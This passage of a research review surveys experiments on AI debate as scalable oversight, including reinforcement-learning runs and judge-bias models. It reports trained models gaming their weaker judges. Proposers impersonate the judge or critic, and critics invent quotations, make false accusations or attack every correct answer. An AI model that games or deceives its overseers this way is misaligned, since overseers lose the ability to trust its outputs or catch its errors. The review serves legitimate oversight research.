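Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. If the first speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the second 60%, the target is 67%, a mild preference. With 90% and 50%, the target is 94%.

After two rounds of this, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only been fine-tuned. The researchers then had each version debate a copy of itself on 433 questions. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Some of what the model learned must therefore have helped the true side more than the false side, since learning only style would have left accuracy unchanged. But the gain in accuracy is small compared with the improvement in win rate, which suggests that much of the new skill helped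 both sides equally.

A plausible explanation is that the trained debater quoted 96% more words than the fine-tuned version. Quotation should help whichever side the story supports, since that side has better passages to choose from. The skill also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge. The different versions' win rates under that judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge.

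Consultants trained in the same way raised their win rate from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate. After training they quoted about 70% less, though this estimate is noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. The correlation between the two judges was only 0.51, so the consultants had probably learned habits that appealed to the judge used to train them. Accuracy falls in the illustration but did not fall here. This may be because the judge was at first too sceptical of these consultants, accepting 36% of their answers when half were right, so some extra persuasion helped correct this.

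The paper also compares debate with two stronger forms of consultancy. The accuracies below are averages over versions of the model from different stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, with no replies | 75% |
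| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between debate and single consultancy appear before either side has answered the other. One-round debates, which allow no reply, produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation played little part in the judge's decisions. This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, in which the opponent's main job is to expose lies. The researchers think the opponent may matter more during training, because a bare assertion looks worse next to a speech with evidence, so debaters are no longer rewarded for unsupported assertions. The opponent's role in training is less certain than the gain itself, because in preliminary results from the same project, comparison conditions without debate's distinctive features showed the same upward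 trend.

The speeches were still flawed after training raised the win rate. In a sample debate between two copies of the fully trained model, about why a family is travelling together, one debater starts a quotation in its second speech and then repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times. Both replies begin by claiming that the opponent's argument "is based on a misinterpretation of" some character's words, an accusation that either side could make in almost any debate. The reward depended only on the judge's confidence, so training did not penalize defects that the judge overlooked or did not hold against the speaker.

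### Earlier results with the same kind of task

Several early experiments with human debaters found that debate did not help judges. Michael and colleagues, who also used hidden stories, found that it did, and credited their longer, more flexible debates, in which the judge could take part. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Evidently, having an opponent did not help judges when the opponent argued badly.

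Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an attempt by Anthropic to train debaters. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a hidden story without seeing the other's. Software checked every quotation against the text, and the judge was told to trust only those that passed. This matters for whether style cancels out, because it prevents the false side from gaining an advantage by inventing passages. Each debater's main reward was the judge's log-odds for its side, the same quantity as in the evidence-plus-style model. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers.

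The debaters became more persuasive, and a rough blind reading of about 30 debates suggested that they also chose better evidence. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But those figures average over weak and strong debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the strength of evenly matched debaters and found no strong effect, which he attributed to the limited ability of models at the time. Accuracy was much worse when one debater was much stronger than the other.

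Khan and colleagues had more success using best-of-N selection instead of training to make debaters more persuasive. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, and the most persuasive gained more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, which means that E in the illustration had grown. Debate also beat consultancy with human judges, who spent more than a thousand hours on the study. Arnesen and colleagues say it is unclear whether accuracy kept rising among debaters as strong as GPT-4. They also say the comparison with consultancy was too easy, because the model judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If a consultant is right in half of cases, a judge who agrees that often can be right in at most 60%.

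In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found some further evidence, on a wider range of tasks, that stronger debaters lead judges to more accurate verdicts. They did no training and presented the study as a check to make before training debaters. The advantage of debate varied across tasks and depended heavily on whether the judge could see what the debaters saw.

### When the judge can already see the evidence

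When the story is hidden from the judge, the judge starts out knowing almost nothing, and a debater can help just by quoting the right sentence. When no information was hidden, debate did not do significantly better in the 2024 experiment than asking the weak judge directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

A later replication found similar results for school mathematics. The researchers took 100 word problems from the GSM8K dataset and generated a wrong answer with a supporting proof for each. Seven models served as debaters and four as judges, and debates lasted a single turn. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently outperform a judge working alone.

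The earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3 illustrates the reason. The question contains everything needed to answer it. A judge that can work out the answer, 67, doesn't need a debate. A debate helps a judge that overlooks the double counting but understands it once a debater mentions that 6 is divisible by both 2 and 3. A weaker judge that can't follow the point can only choose between two confident speeches. Debate about visible evidence can therefore help only with steps that the judge can check but would not have found. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate would be useful only to judges above some minimum level of ability.

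Elasky and colleagues found something similar for code and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of their five pairings of models met both conditions. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, which fits the result for one-round debates about stories. In the experiment by Arcadia Alignment, adding a critic also raised accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

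The follow-up *When does debate help a weak judge?* extended the comparison to olympiad-level mathematics. With the more capable models, debate again beat consultancy, whether or not the debaters could reply to each other. A consultant that gave only an opening speech sometimes did best with the less capable models. Longer consultancies led to much more false agreement.

Results were worse when both debaters could be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako let the participants choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either format. When both answers were wrong, the judge tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and debate strengthened this tendency. Experiments that assign debaters their answers cannot reveal this problem, because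 the experimenters always include the right answer.

Arnesen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 successfully supervised debates between stronger, GPT-4-level models on multiple-choice knowledge questions. No text was hidden from the judge, but the debaters could presumably draw on facts that it lacked. The relevant distinction may therefore be between judges who lack information and judges who cannot reason well enough about the information they have.

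Measuring the effect also requires knowing what the judge would have said before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusts for this, since a judge may already know the answer, or the question may have been in a model's training data. Judges who were less confident at the start benefited more.

### Does the format matter?

Some of the disappointing results may come from the form of the debates. In the prime-counting game, the rules force the debaters to narrow their dispute to a single number. Most experiments with language models use free-form debate, in which debaters write what they like and the judge considers the whole transcript. Anthropic chose this format in 2023, hoping that good norms would emerge as debaters and judge trained together. It expected the process to be less brittle but accepted that some questions would be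 very laborious or impossible to resolve. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the format's limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

In 2026, another group had models work together instead of defending fixed positions. The models looked for the points on which they disagreed, examined the evidence for each claim, and either reached agreement or identified the point on which their disagreement depended. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. However, this compares models given different instructions, so it doesn't show what training on either procedure would produce.

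### Stronger players and better judges

Another 2026 experiment used the pixel game from the original debate paper to vary how hard the players optimized and to compare a frozen judge with one that learned. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge, a small image classifier, only four. In consultancy, one player named a class, such as the digit 7, and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four, usually to lower the judge's score for the named class. The players did not learn. They calculated which moves were best and picked at random from the top ones. By changing how many moves the players picked from, the researchers could set their strength anywhere from random to perfect play.

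The frozen judge had learned to classify images from random cells, not from cells chosen to influence it. As the consultant became stronger, it named the true class less often on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. It found unusual combinations of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. In debate, the accuracy of the named class stayed fairly steady, and with perfect players it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

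Yet debate hardly improved on the much simpler procedure of averaging the judge's opinion over random selections of cells. When the debaters were equally strong, its largest advantage was 2.9 points. The opponent counteracted the tricks but did little to bring out better evidence.

On five of the six sets, judge accuracy rose at first as the consultant became stronger, because the consultant was choosing more informative cells. Accuracy began to fall only once the consultant was between 78% and 95% of the way to perfect play. An experiment that stopped at moderate strength would have shown accuracy rising with persuasiveness. Language model experiments that use best-of-N selection or a short training run could also stop before the decline, although an opponent may delay or prevent it.

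When the players were unequal, a stronger opponent made the named class slightly more likely to be true but made the judge's own classification less accurate, because half of the visible cells were meant to mislead the judge.

The researchers also trained judges on the cells that the players actually chose, recalculating the players' moves each time the judge changed. In one version, both players could name a class, but the judge could not see which. The players often named the same one, so neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. On handwritten digits, the first player's answer was right about 89% to 94% of the time, but the judge was right only about 58%. When the judge could see the named class, it was right about 94% of the time on the same digits, both in consultancy and in the better forms of debate. No form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy on the other images either. The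 judge had learned to accept the named class in most cases while penalising false claims enough to keep the player mostly honest. An opponent had little to add because the judge was no longer easy to fool.

The result with images may not carry over to arguments, because the players could not explain anything, and explanation may be how debate most helps a judge of limited ability. But the experiment is a reason for caution about any advantage debate shows over consultancy when the judge is frozen. The opponent may be protecting a weak judge from manipulation without helping it understand the question any better, and a better judge would not need that protection.

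### When winning and accuracy rise together

The favourable results come mostly from evenly matched debaters who have information the judge lacks and become more persuasive partly by providing more of it. Quoting from a story the judge cannot see suits these conditions unusually well, because the judge can recognise a relevant passage without having read the rest. When the judge can already see everything, a better debater has to supply reasoning instead, and the judge must be able to check it.

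Researchers can look for this directly by tracking how often a debater wins with right answers and with wrong ones as it improves. Khan and colleagues observed that persuasive debaters gained more when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. This comparison is more informative than the debaters' overall win rates.

Hidden text may be a poor stand-in for the situations debate is meant for. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. The person supervising it can read every page and still not know whether it is correct, because they do not understand the science. This situation is closer to the mathematics experiments, where the benefits have been smaller and less reliable.

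Philosophy also seems closer to them, although none of these experiments tested it. An audience at a philosophy talk normally has the argument in front of it, and the difficulty is judging whether it works. If the comparison holds, an audience would learn less about the truth from a philosopher's skill in winning disputes than judges learned from a debater's skill in the experiments with hidden stories. Michael and colleagues also warned that debate might work differently on ethical or political questions. Their judges began with no strong opinion about the answer, which is seldom true of philosophers.

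The amount of training also matters. Arnesen's debaters went through two rounds of preference training against a judge that the researchers had already made harder to exploit. The kind of reinforcement learning that Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues used in 2026 keeps generating new debates as the debaters change, which gives the debaters more chances to find other ways to win the judge over.

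## What do models learn when reinforcement learning rewards winning?

Arnesen and colleagues measured how well the judge did, while the two groups that used reinforcement learning in 2026 looked mainly at whether the proposer's answers improved. Both trained models on proposer-critic debates about competition mathematics. A third group approximated this training with best-of-N selection on code, grid puzzles and formal proofs. These three groups found that a critic usually made proposals more accurate, but they disagree about what happens to the judge and whether the critic needs training.

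### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the math problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model that was better at math than it was. The researchers intended this because they expect developers to use one generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

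The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. Half were for training and half for testing. The baseline was plain RLAIF, in which the judge read only the proposer's solution. In a second condition, a critic wrote a critique before the judge ruled, and in a third, the proposer also wrote a rebuttal. A separate RLVR run gave an approximate upper limit.

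The judge had to rule only on whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the working, which makes its task harder. If the critic exposes a mistake in the working, the answer may still be right by luck, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge should only need to check one small step.

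About half of each batch trained the model as proposer and the rest trained it as critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player training stable, so debate took more steps to reach its best accuracy. They limited critiques and rebuttals, but not private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced a player's reward in proportion to any excess.

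### Measuring the judge

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It uses four counts: correct answers the judge accepts (true positives, TP), wrong answers it rejects (true negatives, TN), wrong answers it accepts (false positives, FP) and correct answers it rejects (false negatives, FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

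A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

The invented training runs from the first section show how this differs from accuracy. The judge was right 64% of the time after run A, where the proposer had become more persuasive, and 55% of the time after run B, where the critic had become more forceful. But its MCC was higher after run B (0.38) than after run A (0.30). Although the judge in run B was much too harsh, a proposer could learn more from its verdicts because a correct answer was 40 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, compared with 21 points in run A.

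Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge exploitation. The score drops whether the judge accepts more wrong answers or rejects more right ones, so they can use it to detect a misleading critic as well as a misleading proposer.

### Where the 45% comes from

In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily. Accuracy improved at first, then declined, because the proposer was getting better at winning approval for wrong answers. With a critic, the reward rose less and MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

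Peak accuracy on the test problems was 0.7263 with the judge alone, 0.7474 with debate and 0.7730 with RLVR, which uses an answer key. RLVR improved on the judge alone by 0.0467, and debate improved on it by 0.0211 without an answer key, about 45% of RLVR's gain.

This percentage is less certain than the accuracies used to calculate it, because it divides one small difference by another. The RLVR figure comes from a single run. The paper gives 0.7585 as the lower end of its plausible range, and at that value debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its range, 0.7369, the share would be 23%. The researchers calculate a 99.87% chance that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

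The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra percentage points, because finding the baseline's peak accuracy requires an answer key. Without one, anyone training the baseline would see the reward climbing and have no reason to stop.

The researchers also looked for the cycling that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018, in which debaters forget old skills and have to relearn them. They matched each version of the proposer against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The critic clearly improved for about the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

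### What the proposer learned without an opponent

In the baseline, the proposer came to rely on assertion. It wrote with unearned authority, used many shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was faulty. Its most distinctive habit was inserting commentary in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. Kenton and colleagues found this impersonation about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%.

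In one late example, a boss delivers nine numbered letters in order, each time putting the new one on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 is finished, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

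The proposer's answer of 128 assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it already, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the older letters that afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. Much of the proposer's solution was approving remarks written as if by the critic and the judge, which repeated the count without questioning the assumption. The real judge followed the same steps and accepted 128.

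During training, the visible part of the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. The judge's weights did not change, so something in the solutions must have been making it less careful.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar split between approval and accuracy in smaller models. Open Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems and marked their own answers, and Zhou trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted. In the main experiment, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low because the required answer format suppressed reasoning. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the true answer, acceptance did not inflate, so the inflation came from the judge's reward rather than the training algorithm.

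The errors looked different from those in the DeepMind baseline. The wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average and were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them after training. Zhou's most effective remedy, which involved no opponent, was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was marking. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute. This works if the judge can solve the problem, but debate is meant for judges that often cannot.

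Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies without an opponent, and both did worse than the baseline. In the first, they showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one. They hoped that seeing a right answer would help the judge reject a wrong one, but the proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the second, they made the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and then declined more steeply.

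Learning to convince a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. When the DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the RLVR model did much better on those problems than on new ones. Models rewarded by the judge showed a smaller gap in reward between the two sets. The team attributes this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could pick up a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and use it on all the others.

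### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer no longer showed the baseline's exploitative habits late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic mainly learned to point out steps the proposer really had skipped or claims it had not justified, and to quibble about the wording of problems, for instance over whether a number should be real or complex. The judge found the first kind of criticism convincing. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

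A good critique could be short. On one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It used a necessary but not sufficient condition for such numbers to exist, and took its answer from the boundary of that condition. The critic explained in under 100 words that no suitable numbers exist at the boundary. The judge checked this and rejected the answer without finding the correct one.

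In another debate, the proposer's solution was correct, but the critic claimed it contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the case, found no contradiction and accepted the solution. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts are weak evidence of how often the judge recognized a bad critique.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Training had this effect because a critic loses votes when it confirms a correct solution.

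Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics that were free to agree or disagree, and these critics showed much less of this tendency to attack correct work. In the three pairings where debate helped, adding a critic lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by judges by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. The tasks and models were different, but the contrast suggests that attacks on correct work come more from the reward than from the critic's role.

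The DeepMind critic also learned to assess solutions more easily than to persuade the judge. A side experiment froze the proposer and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change. This is a problem for the bet behind debate, since being able to tell whether a solution was correct was apparently not enough to make a critic persuasive.

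### A weaker judge

The same team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. The judge was now easy to sway, and the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and used typographical emphasis to make the charge look serious. Its valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes.

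Rebuttals helped with the weakened judge, although they had shown no benefit in preliminary runs with the standard judge. MCC held up best with both a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and rebuttals produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and critiques alone.

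The proposer's rebuttals used emphasis and accusations just as the critiques did, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a calculation but didn't name any error in it. The proposer defended the calculation, and the judge accepted the answer, which was correct. Bluster from both sides may partly cancel out, as in the evidence-plus-style model.

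### Instructions to deceive

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and in one version they told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false. At first the proposer complied clumsily, jumping to answers that its own working did not support and sometimes revealing that it was supposed to be wrong.

As training went on, the proposer stopped following the dishonest prompt and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as with an ordinary prompt. According to the team, solving the problem was an easier way to win than lying. In the baseline with a weakened judge, the model took longer to start exploiting the judge when given the dishonest prompt, perhaps because it first had to learn to ignore its instructions.

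With the weakened judge, the critic that had been told to mislead continued to report nonexistent errors despite training, and the judge continued to accept them. MCC was lower than with an ordinary critic, although the proposer's accuracy improved about as much.

The researchers say this was a fairly mild test, because a model that deceives on instruction may be easier to change than one that has learned to deceive. The result also does not show that debate training favours honesty in general, since the reward overrode both the proposer's instruction to lie and the critic's instruction to confirm correct work. Each role learned what won votes, which was an objection for the critic and usually a correct answer for the proposer.

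### The price of a fair game

All these results depended on limiting what the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training, at least with current models and rules, leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though accuracy remained stable.

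Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write one that will survive any attack. They see this as partly desirable, because it forces the proposer to be overwhelmingly convincing. But they were disappointed that many of the critic's attempts to sway the judge were silly and superficial.

A word limit can also discourage accurate criticism, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic that cannot fit in a subtle point may do better with a simple false accusation, and the judge may then miss the kind of flaw that debate is supposed to expose. The team needed some trial and error to set the limits. On mathematics, they could see accuracy collapse and adjust the rules, but without an answer key it would be hard to know whether a limit was strict enough, or so strict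 that it suppressed good criticism.

### Better proposals, worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with a less reassuring result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, working on the harder problems in the standard MATH dataset. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Further runs used the debaters' own model as a stronger judge. The team compared RLVR and consultancy with two forms of debate. The shorter form ended with the critique. In the longer form, the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

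Proposal accuracy rose in every condition. With the small judge, both forms of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With the stronger judge, which could tell right answers from wrong almost perfectly at the start, all conditions did about equally well.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates with the small judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to denounce every proposal in severe, emotional language, often for not meeting some standard of completeness. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then condemn the same solution in its final turn.

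Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that a proposal is wrong, and nothing rewards it for being honest. The critic also speaks last, so the proposer cannot answer its final accusation. They suggest penalising critics when the proposer can identify a critique as baseless, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They do not know whether such changes would make the game sound or just lead the critic to another trick.

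A proposer can learn even from a judge this bad because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer still earns more on average than a wrong one, so the update favours correct answers. Proposers stop learning from the judge only when it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, for example by rejecting everything.

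The evidence from this experiment is weak because the published curves come from a single random seed and the team put more effort into its debate prompts than into its consultancy prompts.

### A critic without training

Arcadia Alignment used selection instead of training, which let it vary the strength of each side separately. For each question, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some debates it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open-weight judge then gave the probability that the solution was right. In the ideal version of this game, the winning solution is the one that does best against its most damaging critique:

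best solution = the a that maximises min J(a, c) over all critiques c

Here J(a, c) is the probability the judge assigns to solution a being right after reading critique c. The experiment simulated a proposer choosing from up to 20 solutions and a critic choosing from up to 10 critiques.

Without a critic, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate on programming problems but lowered its accuracy. On ARC-AGI grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic helped in most settings and countered the proposer's exploitation of the judge on programming problems. Rebuttals further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On the Lean tasks, giving the proposer extra room to reason helped more than debate did.

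Optimizing the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than using an ordinary one, made no measurable difference to the accuracy of proposals. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a good deal, but using the same critiques to find the harshest one mostly did not, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Extra critiques seem to have helped mainly by giving a steadier estimate of how good a solution was.

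The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because it covered only 28 questions and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming questions, because they were better at finding inputs that made a program fail. On another question, no critic could find such an input, and selecting harder among the critiques made the proposals worse.

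One of the critiques that Arcadia Alignment presents as a success contains a mistake. The disputed program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two outer points, it returned 6. The critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The correct value is 5, since the walk takes one step out, one step back and then an average of three more to reach the other point.

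The critic was right that the program was wrong, but its own calculation was wrong too. A weaker critique of the same program had miscalculated the value as 6, which matched the program's output, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it had little opportunity to check either calculation.

### Where the studies disagree

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
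|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N selection |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Code, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Length of critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Proposal accuracy with a critic | Higher peak than with the judge alone, and it lasts | Higher than in consultancy with a weak judge | Higher in most settings |
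| Judge during debate training | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Rejects more and more correct answers | No training |
| Value of optimizing the critic | Essential, according to preliminary runs | No comparison with a fixed critic | None measurable |

The results for critics in the two reinforcement learning experiments are more similar than the headline results suggest. Critics dominated in the second experiment, where they could write several times as much as those in the DeepMind runs. DeepMind's critics also dominated when they had no word limit. A tight word limit is therefore a likely reason for the different headline results, although the judges and problems differed too.

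The studies differ on how a dominant critic affects the proposer. Proposal accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs but kept rising in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. One possible explanation is that DeepMind's critic won so consistently that the judge's votes no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The Wells experiment ran for about 100 steps and may have stopped before reaching that point.

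Kenton and colleagues criticize the other experiment on different grounds. They argue that its debaters could already solve most of the problems, and that the researchers had to hold them back by capping their reasoning at 768 tokens. If so, accuracy may have improved partly because the debaters learned to fit their solutions within the cap. The experiment would then be weaker evidence that debate can teach a model to solve harder problems.

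Findings also conflict on whether the critic has to learn. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training a proposer against a fixed critic worked no better than using the judge alone, and the team concluded that both had to be trained together. Arcadia's results suggest that a fixed critic provides nearly all the benefit. But Arcadia used best-of-N selection, which treats each question separately, so it could not have revealed a proposer gradually learning a fixed critic's weaknesses.

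The prompts may also matter. Arcadia's instructions forbade the critic to concede, so it was already as hostile as DeepMind's critic became through training. A fair test would use the same judge and problems to train one proposer against a fixed critic with those instructions and another against a critic that keeps learning. Until someone runs that test, Arcadia's result is good evidence about selection but weaker evidence about training.

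None of these experiments involved philosophy, and all of them relied on answer keys to find out what the critics were doing. Without an answer key, an observer of the run by Wells and colleagues would have seen critics object more forcefully and a judge accept fewer proposals, and could easily have mistaken this for rising standards. If philosophers ever drifted in the same direction, they would have no answer key to reveal the mistake.

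## Which judge biases can change the outcome of a debate?

A judge's bias does more harm in training than in a single debate, because training repeatedly rewards even a small advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a debater uses a confident tone in 10% of its speeches, and that those speeches win 5 percentage points more often than the rest. Someone watching a single debate would probably not notice that tone mattered. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of using the tone by e^(ηd), where d is the difference in win rate and η sets the size of the update. With d = 0.05 and η = 1, the debater uses the tone in about 58% of its speeches after 50 updates and 94% after 100. If the judge made just as many mistakes but they didn't depend on tone, d would be zero and the tone would stay at 10%.

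UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* covers the difference between random and systematic error. Researchers can average out random errors by asking more people, but a systematic error comes back each time they ask. A low average error rate doesn't ensure that the judge will usually be right in debates, because debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. If people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could still steer most of their debates into that 1%.

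The post proposes a partial remedy in which one debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may change the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of possible questions. If both debaters are ideally capable, the defender wins only when some argument for the claim would survive that many errors. A commenter asked how anyone could set ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that careful teams could check a sample, or that developers could raise ε until useful work stopped and then lower it a little. Another objection was that the attacker could use all of these changes on the few questions that matter to the claim, which might defeat true claims as well.

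Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. This standard is demanding, but it suits training because training searches for persuasive answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents write research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

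### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

The evidence-plus-style model needs one more term to cover the other kinds of bias:

log(p / (1 − p)) = E + S + B

Here B is the advantage the judge gives the true side for reasons other than what it says or how it says it. The judge may favour the true side's speaking position or role, or may already have believed its answer. If the bias favours the false side, B is negative.

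A judge's preference for jargon belongs in S, so it mostly cancels out in self-play. Debaters keep using jargon, though, because one that stopped would start losing.

Speaking order belongs in B. Suppose the true side has an evidence advantage of 1 and the judge gives the first speaker a bonus of 0.5. The judge is right 82% of the time when the true side speaks first and 62% when it speaks second. Experimenters can remove most of the harm by alternating the order, which gives an average of 72%, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge.

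They cannot do this when the bias favours one role, such as the critic. If the judge accepts criticism without checking it and gives the critic a bonus of 1.5, it approves only 38% of right proposals and 8% of wrong ones. Training the same model in both roles does not help, because the bonus always counts against the proposal.

A judge's prior belief favours an answer, whoever defends it. With the same evidence, a judge who leans towards the wrong answer by 1.5 is right only 38% of the time, and swapping the debaters or their speaking order doesn't change this. The debater defending the true answer can win only by offering better evidence.

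### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway people judging debates. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. The judges, who had not read the story, read six speeches: two that set the scene, two arguments and two rebuttals. The debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any.

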